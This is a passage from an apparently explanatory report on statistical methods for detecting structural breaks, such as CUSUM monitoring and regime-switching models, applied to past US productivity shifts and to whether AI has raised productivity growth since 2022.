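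| Quarters after the break | 40 quarters before | 184 quarters before | Unlimited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With 16 quarters of data after the break, an unlimited history before it is barely better than 46 years, because a longer history shrinks only $1/n_1$ and leaves $1/n_2$ at one sixteenth. Another 16 quarters after the break would help far more.

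The test would still miss a true shift of the size in the table about half the time. The shift has to be about 1.4 times as large for the test to have 80 percent power. Suppose quarterly productivity growth, at an annual rate, has noise of 2.5 points, and trend growth rose by 1 point at the end of 2022. The expected $t$ is then about 1.5, and the test would detect the rise about one time in three, even if the date were known.

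All these figures apply only if the noise in one quarter is unrelated to the noise in the next. If half of it carries over, 16 quarters contain about as much information as six independent ones. If nine-tenths carries over, which is realistic for unemployment, they contain less than two independent quarters would.

### Andrews's end-of-sample test

Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, proposed a test for breaks so recent that there may be only one observation after them. Chow had a test for this case too, but it requires independent, normally distributed noise. Andrews instead compares the latest observations with the series' own past. For a change in the average over the last 16 quarters, the test works as follows:

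1. Fit the average to the whole sample and take the errors for the last 16 quarters. The test statistic is 16 times the square of their average.
2. Compute the same statistic for every earlier run of 16 consecutive quarters, leaving half of each run out when estimating the average.
3. The p-value is the share of earlier runs with a statistic at least as large as the latest one.

The 184 earlier quarters contain 169 overlapping runs of 16 quarters, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level only if no more than eight of those runs were as unusual as the latest one. One deep recession can easily account for more than eight, because it falls within many overlapping runs. A recent change may therefore have to be more unusual than the worst slumps in the data to be significant. Even then, the test shows only that the last four years were unusual, which a severe but temporary shock could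 also explain.

McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, points out that Andrews's test is also not consistent, meaning that its power does not approach 100 percent as the sample grows. This is because the test treats the length of the period after the break as fixed, even as the history before it grows. McCracken adds that the test's power can still be reasonable in simulations.

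Hansen applied the test to the last three years of his GDP data, which included part of the 2008 recession and its aftermath. He ran it on forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead. Only the three-quarter forecast gave a p-value below 0.05. That p-value was 0.02, and it rose to 0.29 in a version of the test meant to have more power. He concluded there was no evidence of a break. But GDP never returned to its earlier trend. A one-time loss of output appears in growth rates as only a few bad quarters, so a test on growth can easily miss it.

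Another option is an ordinary Chow test at a date chosen for reasons outside the data, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This avoids the search and its higher threshold. McCracken's results show that such a test has the most power when the chosen date is the true one. If AI began to affect hiring only in autumn 2024, eight of the 16 quarters after the release would be unaffected, and the measured shift would be half the true one. Other dates are also plausible, including the release of later models and the start of interest-rate increases in March 2022. Testing them all and reporting the strongest result is also a search, so it requires a higher threshold.

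### Conflicting results in short samples

Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), in *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, tested whether growth in US IT investment had stopped moving with GDP growth. The correlation was +0.33 in 2009–2019 and −0.25 in 2021–2025. The difference had a p-value of 0.041, but this rose to 0.164 after they corrected for making four such comparisons. A Quandt-Andrews search found a significant break in the third quarter of 2014, with a statistic of 9.69.

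They infer that the change began well before the AI era. That may be true, but their search could hardly have dated it any later, because it left out 15 percent of the 122 quarters at each end and so could not choose a date after mid-2021. They also used the theoretical threshold without simulating the test, and Hansen's GDP example shows how much difference simulation can make.

In the Irish data, the correlation between growth in data-center electricity use and growth in GDP rose sharply, from −0.14 before 2021 to +0.41 afterward. But with only 39 quarters in total, the test statistic was 2.68, far below the threshold for a statistically significant break. A test on such a short series can miss a real break, so this result is not evidence that the relationship stayed the same.

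Two methods can also give opposite answers on the same data. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, examined 172 months of Canadian unemployment and inflation. An algorithm that, like Bai and Perron's, looks for the best way to divide a series found breaks in unemployment in May 2017 and January 2024. A CUSUM test, which adds up a model's forecast errors to see whether they drift, found no instability (p = 0.667). The two methods disagreed in the same way on inflation.

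Agyekum trusts the dividing algorithm more because the CUSUM test has low power against some kinds of change. But the CUSUM test also used a model in which each month's unemployment depends on the previous month's, so it can treat a long slump as a temporary shock that fades slowly. The dividing algorithm has no such carry-over, so it is more likely to make the slump a separate segment. Fourteen years of data don't show whether the January 2024 break is a lasting change or part of an ordinary cycle.

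### Finding a break and explaining it

A precise date can make a break look explained when it is not. New Zealand introduced rebates for electric cars in July 2021 and ended them in December 2023. Dunker and Garg found breaks in June 2021 and December 2023, which match those dates so closely that it would be natural to credit the policy with both.

They then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in New Zealand with the change in Queensland, Australia. Queensland had no rebates when New Zealand's began, yet its registrations grew by a similar proportion over the following months. The average effect of introducing the rebates was not statistically significant, though there were signs that they gradually sped up adoption. But when the rebates ended, registrations fell by about 72 percent relative to Queensland, partly because buyers had rushed to purchase before the deadline.

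## How can a break be detected while the data are still arriving?

An economist can detect a break while data are still arriving by adding up the evidence from each new observation and reporting a break once the total passes a threshold that allows for repeated checking. With productivity data alone, it takes about nine years on average to become 95 percent sure of a typical shift in US productivity growth, though using other series as well can shorten the wait.

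### Why repeated tests fail

The tests in the previous section limit the risk of a false alarm only if an economist runs them once. Suppose she tests every month, at the 5 percent level, whether a series' average since some starting date differs from its known earlier value. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19 percent after 10 tests, 32 percent after 50 and 53 percent after 1,000. The chance rises slowly because successive tests share most of their data. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that anyone who keeps rerunning such a test will, with probability one, eventually report a break that doesn't exist.

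The sum of $n$ independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and the test signals a break when the sum exceeds $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$ in either direction. At any one date, the sum has only a 5 percent chance of being that large. But the sum changes with each new error, and if the test is repeated for long enough, it will eventually exceed the threshold even without a break. Sequential methods avoid this by using a threshold that accounts for all the later checks.

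### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in factories. The older Shewhart chart raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. It ignored earlier measurements, so it was slow to detect small changes. Page's method adds the evidence up. If a series has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and its average may rise by $\delta$, the rule is

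$$W_t = \max\left\{0,\; W_{t-1} + \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,(y_t - m)\right\}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the old average and the new one. The added term is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely the new observation is after the change than before it. It is negative on average before the change and positive on average afterward. The floor at zero keeps years of ordinary data from building up a deficit that later evidence would first have to cancel.

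The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* estimates that US productivity growth has alternated between trends of 1.3 and 3.0 percent a year. With quarterly noise of 3 points at an annual rate, each quarter adds 0.19 × (growth − 2.15). Growth of 4 percent adds 0.35, and growth of 1 percent subtracts 0.22. The choice of threshold then sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay:

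| Average time between false alarms | Threshold for $W$ | Average delay after a break |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.3 | 13 quarters |
| 100 years | 3.6 | 20 quarters |
| 250 years | 4.5 | 26 quarters |

About half of all alarms in the first row would be wrong, because false alarms would be as frequent as real breaks. The Cleveland Fed's model finds lasting shifts in 1973, 1997 and 2005, or about one every 25 years since the late 1940s.

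*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) cites a proof that the CUSUM is the best procedure by the usual standard, which is the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change among methods with the same average time between false alarms. The proof requires independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, and economists have neither.

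### The boundary of Chu, White and Stinchcombe

Page's CUSUM will also raise a false alarm eventually, because it controls only how long that takes on average. Chu and colleagues instead limit the probability that a false alarm *ever* occurs. Their CUSUM monitoring works as follows:

1. Fit a model to $T$ past observations that are assumed to contain no break.
2. Forecast each new observation, and measure the error in standard deviations.
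3. Add up the errors since monitoring began.
4. Report a break if the sum, positive or negative, is larger than

$$\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\ln(t/T) + 2\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

$t$ counts all observations, including the first $T$, and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm. Because the boundary rises a little faster than $\sqrt{t}$, a sum of pure noise may never reach it.

This guarantee delays detection because it requires a higher boundary. With 100 quarters of history and $\alpha$ = 5 percent, the boundary after 16 quarters of monitoring is 26.7, compared with 7.8 for a single ordinary test. Detection also slows because each new observation after a break moves the estimated average toward its new level, making later forecast errors smaller. If productivity growth shifted from 1.3 to 3.0 percent just as monitoring began, the sum would take about 85 quarters to reach the boundary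 on its average path.

A break is even harder to detect when it comes long after monitoring began, because the sum then includes years of earlier errors that only add noise. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, therefore add up the errors from the latest observation backward. In their simulated series of 200 observations with a break nine-tenths of the way through, the standard CUSUM test found the break 6 percent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate, and the backward version found it 56 percent of the time.

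The backward test works only once, on a fixed sample. For continuous monitoring, Otto and Breitung repeat the backward sums at every date and use a higher threshold. In the same simulation, this version detected the break 25 percent of the time. It performed slightly worse than the standard test when the break came early.

### Hamilton's regime-switching model

A CUSUM gives an alarm or no alarm. Often a probability is more useful, and a regime-switching model provides one. James Hamilton, the critic of the Hodrick-Prescott filter, introduced the model to the study of business cycles in 1989. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains a simple version in which growth has one average in each of two states, plus noise:

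$$y_t = m_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

The state $s_t$ is not directly observable, and it changes according to transition probabilities, the chances of staying in the current state or moving to the other one. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, estimated that productivity growth stays in the high state from one quarter to the next with probability 0.989 and in the low state with probability 0.984. High-growth periods would therefore last about 91 quarters on average and low-growth periods about 63. The Kalman updating rule above assumes that the trend changes slightly every quarter, whereas this model lets growth stay in one state for decades and then jump to the other.

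Suppose the probability of high growth is 5 percent, and the next quarter's growth turns out to be 5 percent at an annual rate. The update has three steps:

1. Allow for a switch. Before the new figure arrives, the probability of high growth is 0.05 × 0.989 + 0.95 × 0.016 = 0.065.
2. Compare the likelihoods. With averages of 3.0 and 1.3 and noise of 3 points, growth of 5 percent is 1.71 times as likely in the high state as in the low one.
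3. Apply Bayes' rule. The odds of high growth were 0.065 to 0.935, or 0.069. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.118, which is a probability of 10.6 percent.

The result is the starting point for the following quarter. The table continues the example for a year.

| Quarter | Growth (percent) | Probability of high growth before the figure | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
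| 2 | 1 | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 16.3% | 18.6% |

Growth averaged 3.25 percent over the year, above the average for the high-growth state, but the probability of high growth is still below one in five.

Recessions are easier to detect than shifts in productivity growth. In Hamilton's model of GDP, growth averages 4.5 percent in expansions and is negative in recessions, so the gap is more than 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for productivity. With the same amount of noise, each quarter of data would provide at least seven times as much evidence.

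Researchers have to estimate the averages, the noise and the transition probabilities from past data, usually by choosing the values that make the observed series most likely. That requires a history with several switches. Kahn and Rich note that a shorter sample would contain few or none, making it impossible to estimate the chance of switching. It is also hard to test whether there are two states at all. If there is only one, the switching probabilities have no true values, so the usual test thresholds are not valid, much as with an unknown break date.

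The model also allows growth to move only between states already seen in the data, so if AI raised trend growth to 5 percent, a two-state model would only classify it as high growth. Setting the probability of staying in the new state to one turns the switch into a permanent break, and the same three steps give the probability that the break has already happened. Albert Shiryaev worked out this version in the 1960s. If the model and the prior beliefs are right, an alarm at 95 percent probability is false no more than 5 percent of the time. Bayesian online change-point detection extends the idea by keeping a probability for every possible date of the latest break, and it doesn't require the new average in advance.

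### Real-time and retrospective probabilities

The probabilities in the table are filtered, or real-time, which means they use only the data up to the quarter in question. A smoothed, or retrospective, probability also uses later data. Suppose later data made it certain that growth was in the high state in quarter 2. High growth rarely begins in any particular quarter, so it had probably begun by quarter 1. The smoothed probability for quarter 1 would then be 88 percent (0.106 × 0.989 / 0.119), compared with a filtered probability of 10.6 percent.

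Charts of past regimes usually show smoothed probabilities, which use later data and so make breaks look much easier to recognize than they were at the time. For the end of 1998, Kahn and Rich's model put the probability of high growth at 0.95 in retrospect but only 0.69 on data through that quarter. Waiting even one quarter can help. Hamilton's published recession probabilities for each quarter use GDP through the following quarter. Since 2005 he has left them unrevised, and he judges that they track the official recession dates very well.

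### The expected delay

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so it adds the log-likelihood ratio to the logarithm of the odds. For normal noise this is the term in Page's CUSUM, $(\delta/\sigma^2)(y_t - m)$. After a break, $y_t$ is above the midpoint by $\delta/2$ on average, so each observation adds on average

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\times\frac{\delta}{2} = \frac{\text{shift}^2}{2\times\text{noise}^2}$$

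to the log-odds. The delay is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\text{required rise in log-odds}}{\text{shift}^2 / (2\times\text{noise}^2)}$$

For productivity growth, the shift is 1.7 points and the noise about 3, so each quarter adds 1.7² / (2 × 3²) = 0.16 to the log-odds of a break. Going from a probability of 5 percent to 95 percent raises the log-odds from −2.94 to +2.94, an increase of 5.89, which takes about 37 quarters, or just over nine years. The delays in the CUSUM table are shorter because its thresholds are lower and the floor at zero keeps early declines from accumulating.

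The delay depends strongly on the noise figure, which enters as a square. Kahn and Rich report that quarterly productivity growth had a standard deviation of 3.61 points from 1947 to 2002, but 2.99 in 1974–95 and 2.53 from 1996 on. Their models' forecasts one quarter ahead were typically off by about 3.0 points, so 3 is a reasonable middle value. The delay would be 26 quarters with a figure of 2.53 and 53 quarters with 3.61.

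| Case | Log-odds gained per quarter | Quarters from 5 to 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 1.7, noise 3.0 | 0.16 | 37 |
| Noise cut to 1.5 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Shift doubled to 3.4 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Shift of only 1.0 | 0.06 | 106 |
| Three series, unrelated noise | 0.48 | 12 |
| Three series, noise correlated at 0.5 | 0.24 | 24 |

Analysts can't control the size of the shift and mostly can't control the noise in productivity data, so the practical option is to add more series. Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, suggest that monitoring several series together may reveal a change faster or more reliably if they all break at once. Kahn and Rich looked for such series in standard growth theory, which implies that productivity, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked grow at the same rate in the long run. With productivity as the only trending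 series, their model ended in 2002 with an inconclusive probability of about 0.5, compared with 0.97 when it used all three.

This may work less well for AI. The theory assumes that labor's share of income is constant in the long run. If AI lowers that share, pay will grow more slowly than productivity, and the pay data will count as evidence against a productivity break even if the break is real.

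### What the approximation leaves out

The figure of 37 quarters is an average. If the same break happened many times with different noise, the probability would reach 95 percent within about four years in about 10 percent of cases, and would take more than 16 years in about another 10 percent.

The formula also ignores the chance of a switch between regimes. In the regime-switching model, this chance speeds up the early stages, when it adds more to the log-odds than the data do. Close to 95 percent, however, the chance that high growth has just ended subtracts 0.19 from the log-odds each quarter under Kahn and Rich's transition probabilities, more than the 0.16 that an average quarter of data adds. With productivity data alone, the probability would therefore tend to stay just below 95 percent.

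Serial correlation, the carry-over of noise from one quarter to the next, usually weakens the evidence here, as it did for the tests in the previous section. If half of the noise carried over, the detection delay would be around 110 quarters. Otto and Breitung correct the threshold in one version of their test by estimating the noise's long-run variance, but they warn that such estimates can be unreliable in samples of ordinary size.

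A temporary boom is the special case of this that makes shocks hardest to tell from breaks. Three years of 3.0 percent growth add 1.9 to the log-odds of a break, enough to raise its probability from 5 to 27 percent, whether or not the growth will last. Kahn and Rich include hours worked and a separate business-cycle component to reduce this problem, but their model still gave several false alarms in real time, mostly during recoveries.

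A gradual change takes longer to detect than a sudden one. Suppose trend growth rises steadily from 1.3 to 3.0 percent over ten years. For the first five years, growth is below the midpoint of 2.15 percent, so the average quarter counts as evidence against a break. Even if the estimated probability of a break never falls below 5 percent, it takes about 67 quarters to reach 95 percent.

The size of the shift is also unknown. If growth rose only to 2.0 percent, a method that compares 1.3 with 3.0 would on average keep favoring 1.3, however long the data ran. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes two remedies. One is to test every plausible shift and keep the one that fits best, and the other is to average the evidence over all of them. The first is another search, so it needs a higher threshold.

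Finally, the formula treats each figure as final, but statistical agencies revise them. In September 2024, a revision of the national accounts raised productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 points a year. The Cleveland Fed's probability of high growth was low that August and 41 percent by November. The same revision raised growth in hourly pay by 0.35 points and in consumption per hour by 0.28. Errors that move all three series in the same direction do not cancel, so adding more series protects less against bad data than against ordinary noise.

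## How long did past shifts in productivity growth take to recognize, and has a new one begun?

Forecasters took five or six years to recognize the full size of the productivity slowdown that began in 1973, and about four years to recognize the acceleration of the mid-1990s. US productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s, but the evidence that this will last is mixed, and the evidence that AI caused it is weaker.

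The Cleveland Fed reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996. Growth then returned to 2.9 percent for ten years and fell to 1.6 percent for the 15 years through 2022. Each of these shifts was about as large as the usual year-to-year variation, so a year or two of unusual growth was weak evidence that the trend had changed.

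### The 1973 slowdown

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of trend productivity growth that the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published in most years of the 1970s. The council's estimate was 2.8 percent at the start of the decade. It fell to 2.4 percent in early 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977, and reached 1.5 percent only in 1979. The economist George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and academic economists did not begin to agree that productivity growth had slowed until the end of the decade.

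The deep recession of 1973–75 made the slowdown harder to see. Productivity usually falls when a recession starts and rises during the recovery, so the weak figures could look like the result of a temporary shock. The recovery then seemed to support that explanation. Edge and colleagues calculated a simple estimate of trend productivity growth from the figures published at the time. It fell from 2.7 percent in early 1974 to 1.7 percent in 1976, but rose to 2.0 percent a year later.

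The delay probably did harm. According to the conventional account, which Kahn and Rich repeat with some caution, policymakers kept overestimating how much the economy could produce, so they set interest rates too low, and double-digit inflation followed.

### How forecasters learned in the 1990s

The next shift was an acceleration, which economists now usually date to the mid-1990s, but the forecasts made at the time hardly changed until 2000. The table shows estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The last column is a trend estimate that Edge and colleagues calculated from the productivity figures available each January.

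| Early in | CBO | CEA | SPF | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For the last column, Edge and colleagues used the Kalman updating rule with $K$ set to 0.115 a year. In January 2001, for example, the latest figure for growth in 2000 was 4.4 percent, 2.5 points above the previous estimate of 1.9 percent. The rule raised the estimate by 0.115 × 2.5, or 0.29 points, to 2.2 percent.

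This one-line rule closely tracks the professional forecasts, including their dips in 1997 and 2002. Edge and colleagues took $K$ from an earlier estimate for GDP growth rather than choosing it to fit the forecasts, and later found that a value of about 0.10 would have fit slightly better.

A $K$ of 0.115 a year is about 0.03 a quarter, which implies slower updating than any row in the table of Kalman gains above. After a growth shift, the estimate takes nearly six years to reflect half of the change and about 19 years to reflect 90 percent. With a shift of 1.4 points, eight years of data would raise the estimate by about 0.9 points. The CBO and the council each raised its own estimate by 0.9 points between 1995 and 2004.

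It would be unfair to call the forecasters slow, because the data give little help in choosing $K$. Edge and colleagues also tried a $K$ of 0.22, and by 2004 the estimate had overshot to 3.2 percent. One study they cite could not rule out a $K$ of zero, which would mean that the trend never moves. Even a formal test for a single break in annual growth from 1948 to 2003 found only weak evidence of one in the nonfarm business sector, with a p-value of about 0.10. Allowing for only one break made the test less likely to detect a change, because a slowdown and a later acceleration partly cancel.

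Other economists disagreed about how much of the acceleration was cyclical. In 2000 Robert Gordon, a prominent skeptic about the productivity effects of computers, attributed about half of it to the business cycle and much of the rest to the technology sector. Kahn and Rich point out that this argument is partly circular. Gordon assumed that trend GDP growth had not risen, so output appeared to be far above trend and the boom looked cyclical. The productivity data were also consistent with faster trend growth, which would have implied a smaller output gap and a smaller cyclical effect.

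### The part played by revisions

Forecasters in the 1990s also had misleading data. The St. Louis Fed's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three vintages of the same series. In the official figures available in September 1996, growth averaged 0.89 percent a year in 1989–95. The estimate for those years had risen to 1.40 percent by February 2000 and 1.51 percent by June 2026.

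The revisions to single years were larger. Each row shows the growth rates, in percent, as published in January of the year on the left.

| Published in | Growth in 1995 | in 1996 | in 1997 | in 1998 | in 1999 | in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.2 | 0.7 | | | | |
| 1998 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | | | |
| 1999 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | | |
| 2000 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | |
| 2001 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
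| 2004 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

In early 1997, the available data showed productivity growth slowing rather than accelerating. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, put trend growth at 1.1 percent that year, the average for the preceding 23 years in the data he had. Two years later, the growth estimate for 1996 had more than tripled. Later revisions can also lower estimates, as they did for 2000, when the figure eventually fell from 4.4 percent to 2.8 percent.

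Much of the jump in forecasts in early 2000 came from revisions to data for earlier years. Late in 1999, the statisticians who compile the national accounts began to count business spending on software as investment and changed several other methods. The updating rule's estimate rose by 0.5 percentage points in January 2000, from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. The new figure for 1999 accounts for only 0.115 × (2.8 − 1.4), or 0.16 points, of the rise. The remaining third of a point came from the revisions to earlier years.

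A revision of this kind can raise estimates of the trend without adding any evidence of a break. The council calculated that the changes in method added 0.4 points a year to measured GDP growth in 1987–94 but only 0.2 points in 1995–98, which made the acceleration between the two periods look slightly smaller.

Even with accurate data, the forecasters would have been slow. When Edge and colleagues ran the same rule on the figures published in 2004, the estimate for 1997 rose from 1.0 percent in real time to 1.7 percent, but the estimate for 2000 was unchanged at 1.9 percent. Bad data explain why forecasts fell in 1997, but the slow response after that came mostly from the small $K$.

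In 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that the gains from information technology were real and that the official figures had not yet captured them. This supported his case for delaying interest-rate increases, even though GDP growth was strong enough that the Federal Reserve would normally have raised them.

Greenspan was right about 1996 and the years that followed. The revised data support him less for the years before, since they put growth in 1989–95 at 1.51 percent, the average of the slow decades. His success is also only one case. In the 1970s, policymakers also trusted their view of the trend over the incoming figures, but the figures turned out to be correct.

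### The regime-switching model's record

The Cleveland Fed tested Kahn and Rich's regime-switching model, which also uses pay and consumption, on the data as published each August. The model now dates the acceleration to early 1997. The probability of high growth had clearly risen by August 1998, and a year later the real-time probabilities nearly matched those calculated with hindsight. The model dates the slowdown to early 2005. The probability of high growth had clearly fallen by August 2006, and the two estimates nearly matched by August 2007. The delay was about two years in both cases.

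That is much faster than the nine years calculated above for productivity data alone, but the model's lead over human forecasters is smaller than it seems. The two years are counted from the break date the model now gives. In their 2003 paper, Kahn and Rich note that productivity had already sped up in 1996, and say that one could be fairly confident of a switch only with data through the end of 1999. The professional forecasters raised their estimates in February 2000. The model mainly added an earlier partial signal, the 0.69 mentioned above for the end of 1998, when the forecasters had barely changed their estimates.

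The mid-2000s slowdown is a fairer test of Kahn and Rich's model than the 1990s boom, because they built the model knowing about the boom but could not have known in 2003 that it would soon end.

Besides these two successes, the model has given false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–09 recession. It gave another during the pandemic. Output per hour jumped as low-output businesses closed, so the 2021 data gave some sign of a shift to high growth, but by 2022 the model showed that the surge had been brief. Even with hindsight, the model cannot clearly classify the mid-1980s or the early 1990s. An early rise in the probability of high growth has therefore been a false alarm at least as often as it has led to a lasting shift.

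### The current readings

The Cleveland Fed's 41 percent for late 2024 was an early rise of this kind, and it followed a data revision. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a regime-switching model separately to labor productivity and to TFP. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it estimates the probability of high growth at 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP. The two banks use different series and models, so the difference between 41 and 57 percent does not measure how much the evidence grew in a year.

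San Francisco Fed economists find some encouragement in the 1990s. When they end the data in 1997, their model again gives rising but inconclusive probabilities, with a stronger signal from labor productivity than from TFP. Labor productivity had also begun to pull away from TFP around mid-1996, much as it has since 2022. They add that the exercise uses revised data, so the actual uncertainty in 1997 was greater.

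This resemblance is weak evidence because the earlier episode was chosen for comparison with the knowledge that it ended in a boom. The evidence would be stronger if the false starts had looked different at the same stage.

Employment boomed in the 1990s but has hardly grown over the past three years. In a model by Edge and colleagues, the response of employment to faster trend growth depends on how quickly people recognize the change. If they take years to notice, they treat each good year as a temporary gain, and interest rates rise only gradually while firms hire and invest more. If they recognize it at once, they expect to be richer and want to spend more now, which drives up interest rates and makes investment and employment fall. Today's mix of weak hiring and booming AI investment fits neither case well.

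Official figures since the end of 2025 have been erratic, and so have their revisions:

- For the fourth quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported growth of 2.8 percent at an annual rate. The revised figure, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports, was 1.8 percent.
- For the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau lowered its estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, according to Quartz (2026).
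- The second quarter stands at 2.1 percent.
- For the third quarter, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate. On December 8 the Bureau raised it to 4.9 percent, as Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports, because GDP had grown much faster than first estimated.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter. The current estimate is 2.4 percent.

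By a rough calculation, data from the first three quarters of 2026 barely change the probability that productivity is in a high-growth state. The calculation starts from the San Francisco Fed's 57 percent and uses the simple two-state model from the previous section, with growth of 3.0 or 1.3 percent and noise of 3 points. Growth of 0.3, 2.1 and 4.9 percent in the three quarters raises the probability to about 61 percent. If the third-quarter figure had stayed at the first estimate of 3.6 percent, the probability would have fallen to 55 percent, so whether the data count for or against high growth depends on one revision.

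The longer record doesn't settle the question either. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, calculates that labor productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted a decade, GDP per person would be about 7 percent higher than otherwise. But with quarterly noise of 2.5 points, 40 quarters before the shift and 16 after it, the formula for a break at a known date gives a $t$ of about 0.95, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The rise of 0.7 points is about half the size of the earlier shifts, and four years of it could easily be chance.

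### What happened before generative AI

The pickup, if real, began in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release and well before AI investment was large relative to the economy. Syverson concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the sole initial cause. He notes that workers had been changing jobs more often and people had been starting more businesses since the pandemic, and that the timing of both matches the start of the acceleration.

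Federal Reserve staff take a similar view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier factors. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but they think AI is likely to eventually have large and persistent effects on productivity.

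Some of the strong growth of 2023 may have come from the repair of supply chains after the pandemic, which raises output per hour only until firms are back to normal. The Cleveland Fed also counts the gains from remote work as transitory, though they may take several years to play out. In that case, remote work would raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. New businesses could raise productivity growth for longer if they keep replacing less productive ones. In 2024 it was still too early to say whether the higher rate of business formation would outlast the pandemic.

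Timing can rule out AI as the reason productivity growth first picked up, but the original cause may have faded since and AI may have taken its place. Syverson acknowledges this possibility and thinks AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the acceleration lasts. By 2025, AI investment was large enough to be obvious in the national figures, and more firms were using AI.

### More equipment or fewer hires

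The gap between labor productivity and TFP suggests another explanation, since extra equipment raises only the first. The San Francisco Fed interprets the recent data as showing that investment has given workers better tools, such as software and computing capacity, but has not yet made the economy more efficient overall. These investments keep productivity growing faster only as long as equipment per hour also grows faster. If AI investment levels off, output per hour will stay at its higher level but will no longer grow faster than before.

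Economists disagree about whether the gap exists. Syverson says in a footnote that the pattern he finds in labor productivity also holds for TFP. The San Francisco Fed's TFP series adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines, which may explain the disagreement. If so, some of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from firms running their existing operations harder, which is usually temporary.

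It is also hard to measure how much AI investment has added to output. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers to GDP growth. The contributions were considerable from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but they varied a lot between quarters because the US imports much of the equipment, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. Soto, Thieu and Allen also warn that statisticians may wrongly credit some of AI's gains to equipment instead of TFP, or the reverse.

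When output grows about 2.5 percent a year with almost no additional workers, output per hour has to rise. Weak hiring could be a result of higher productivity or a cause of it. Firms may need fewer people because AI has made their existing workers more productive. Or they may be reluctant to hire for other reasons and get by with the staff they have, in which case productivity growth could slow again once they resume hiring.

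Labor supply can have the same effect. In 2024 the Cleveland Fed considered the strong productivity figures even more impressive because the labor force was growing quickly, which normally slows productivity growth by spreading equipment over more workers. Employment has barely risen since then, so by the same reasoning the productivity growth over that period is somewhat less impressive than it looks.

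### Brynjolfsson's case that the gains have begun

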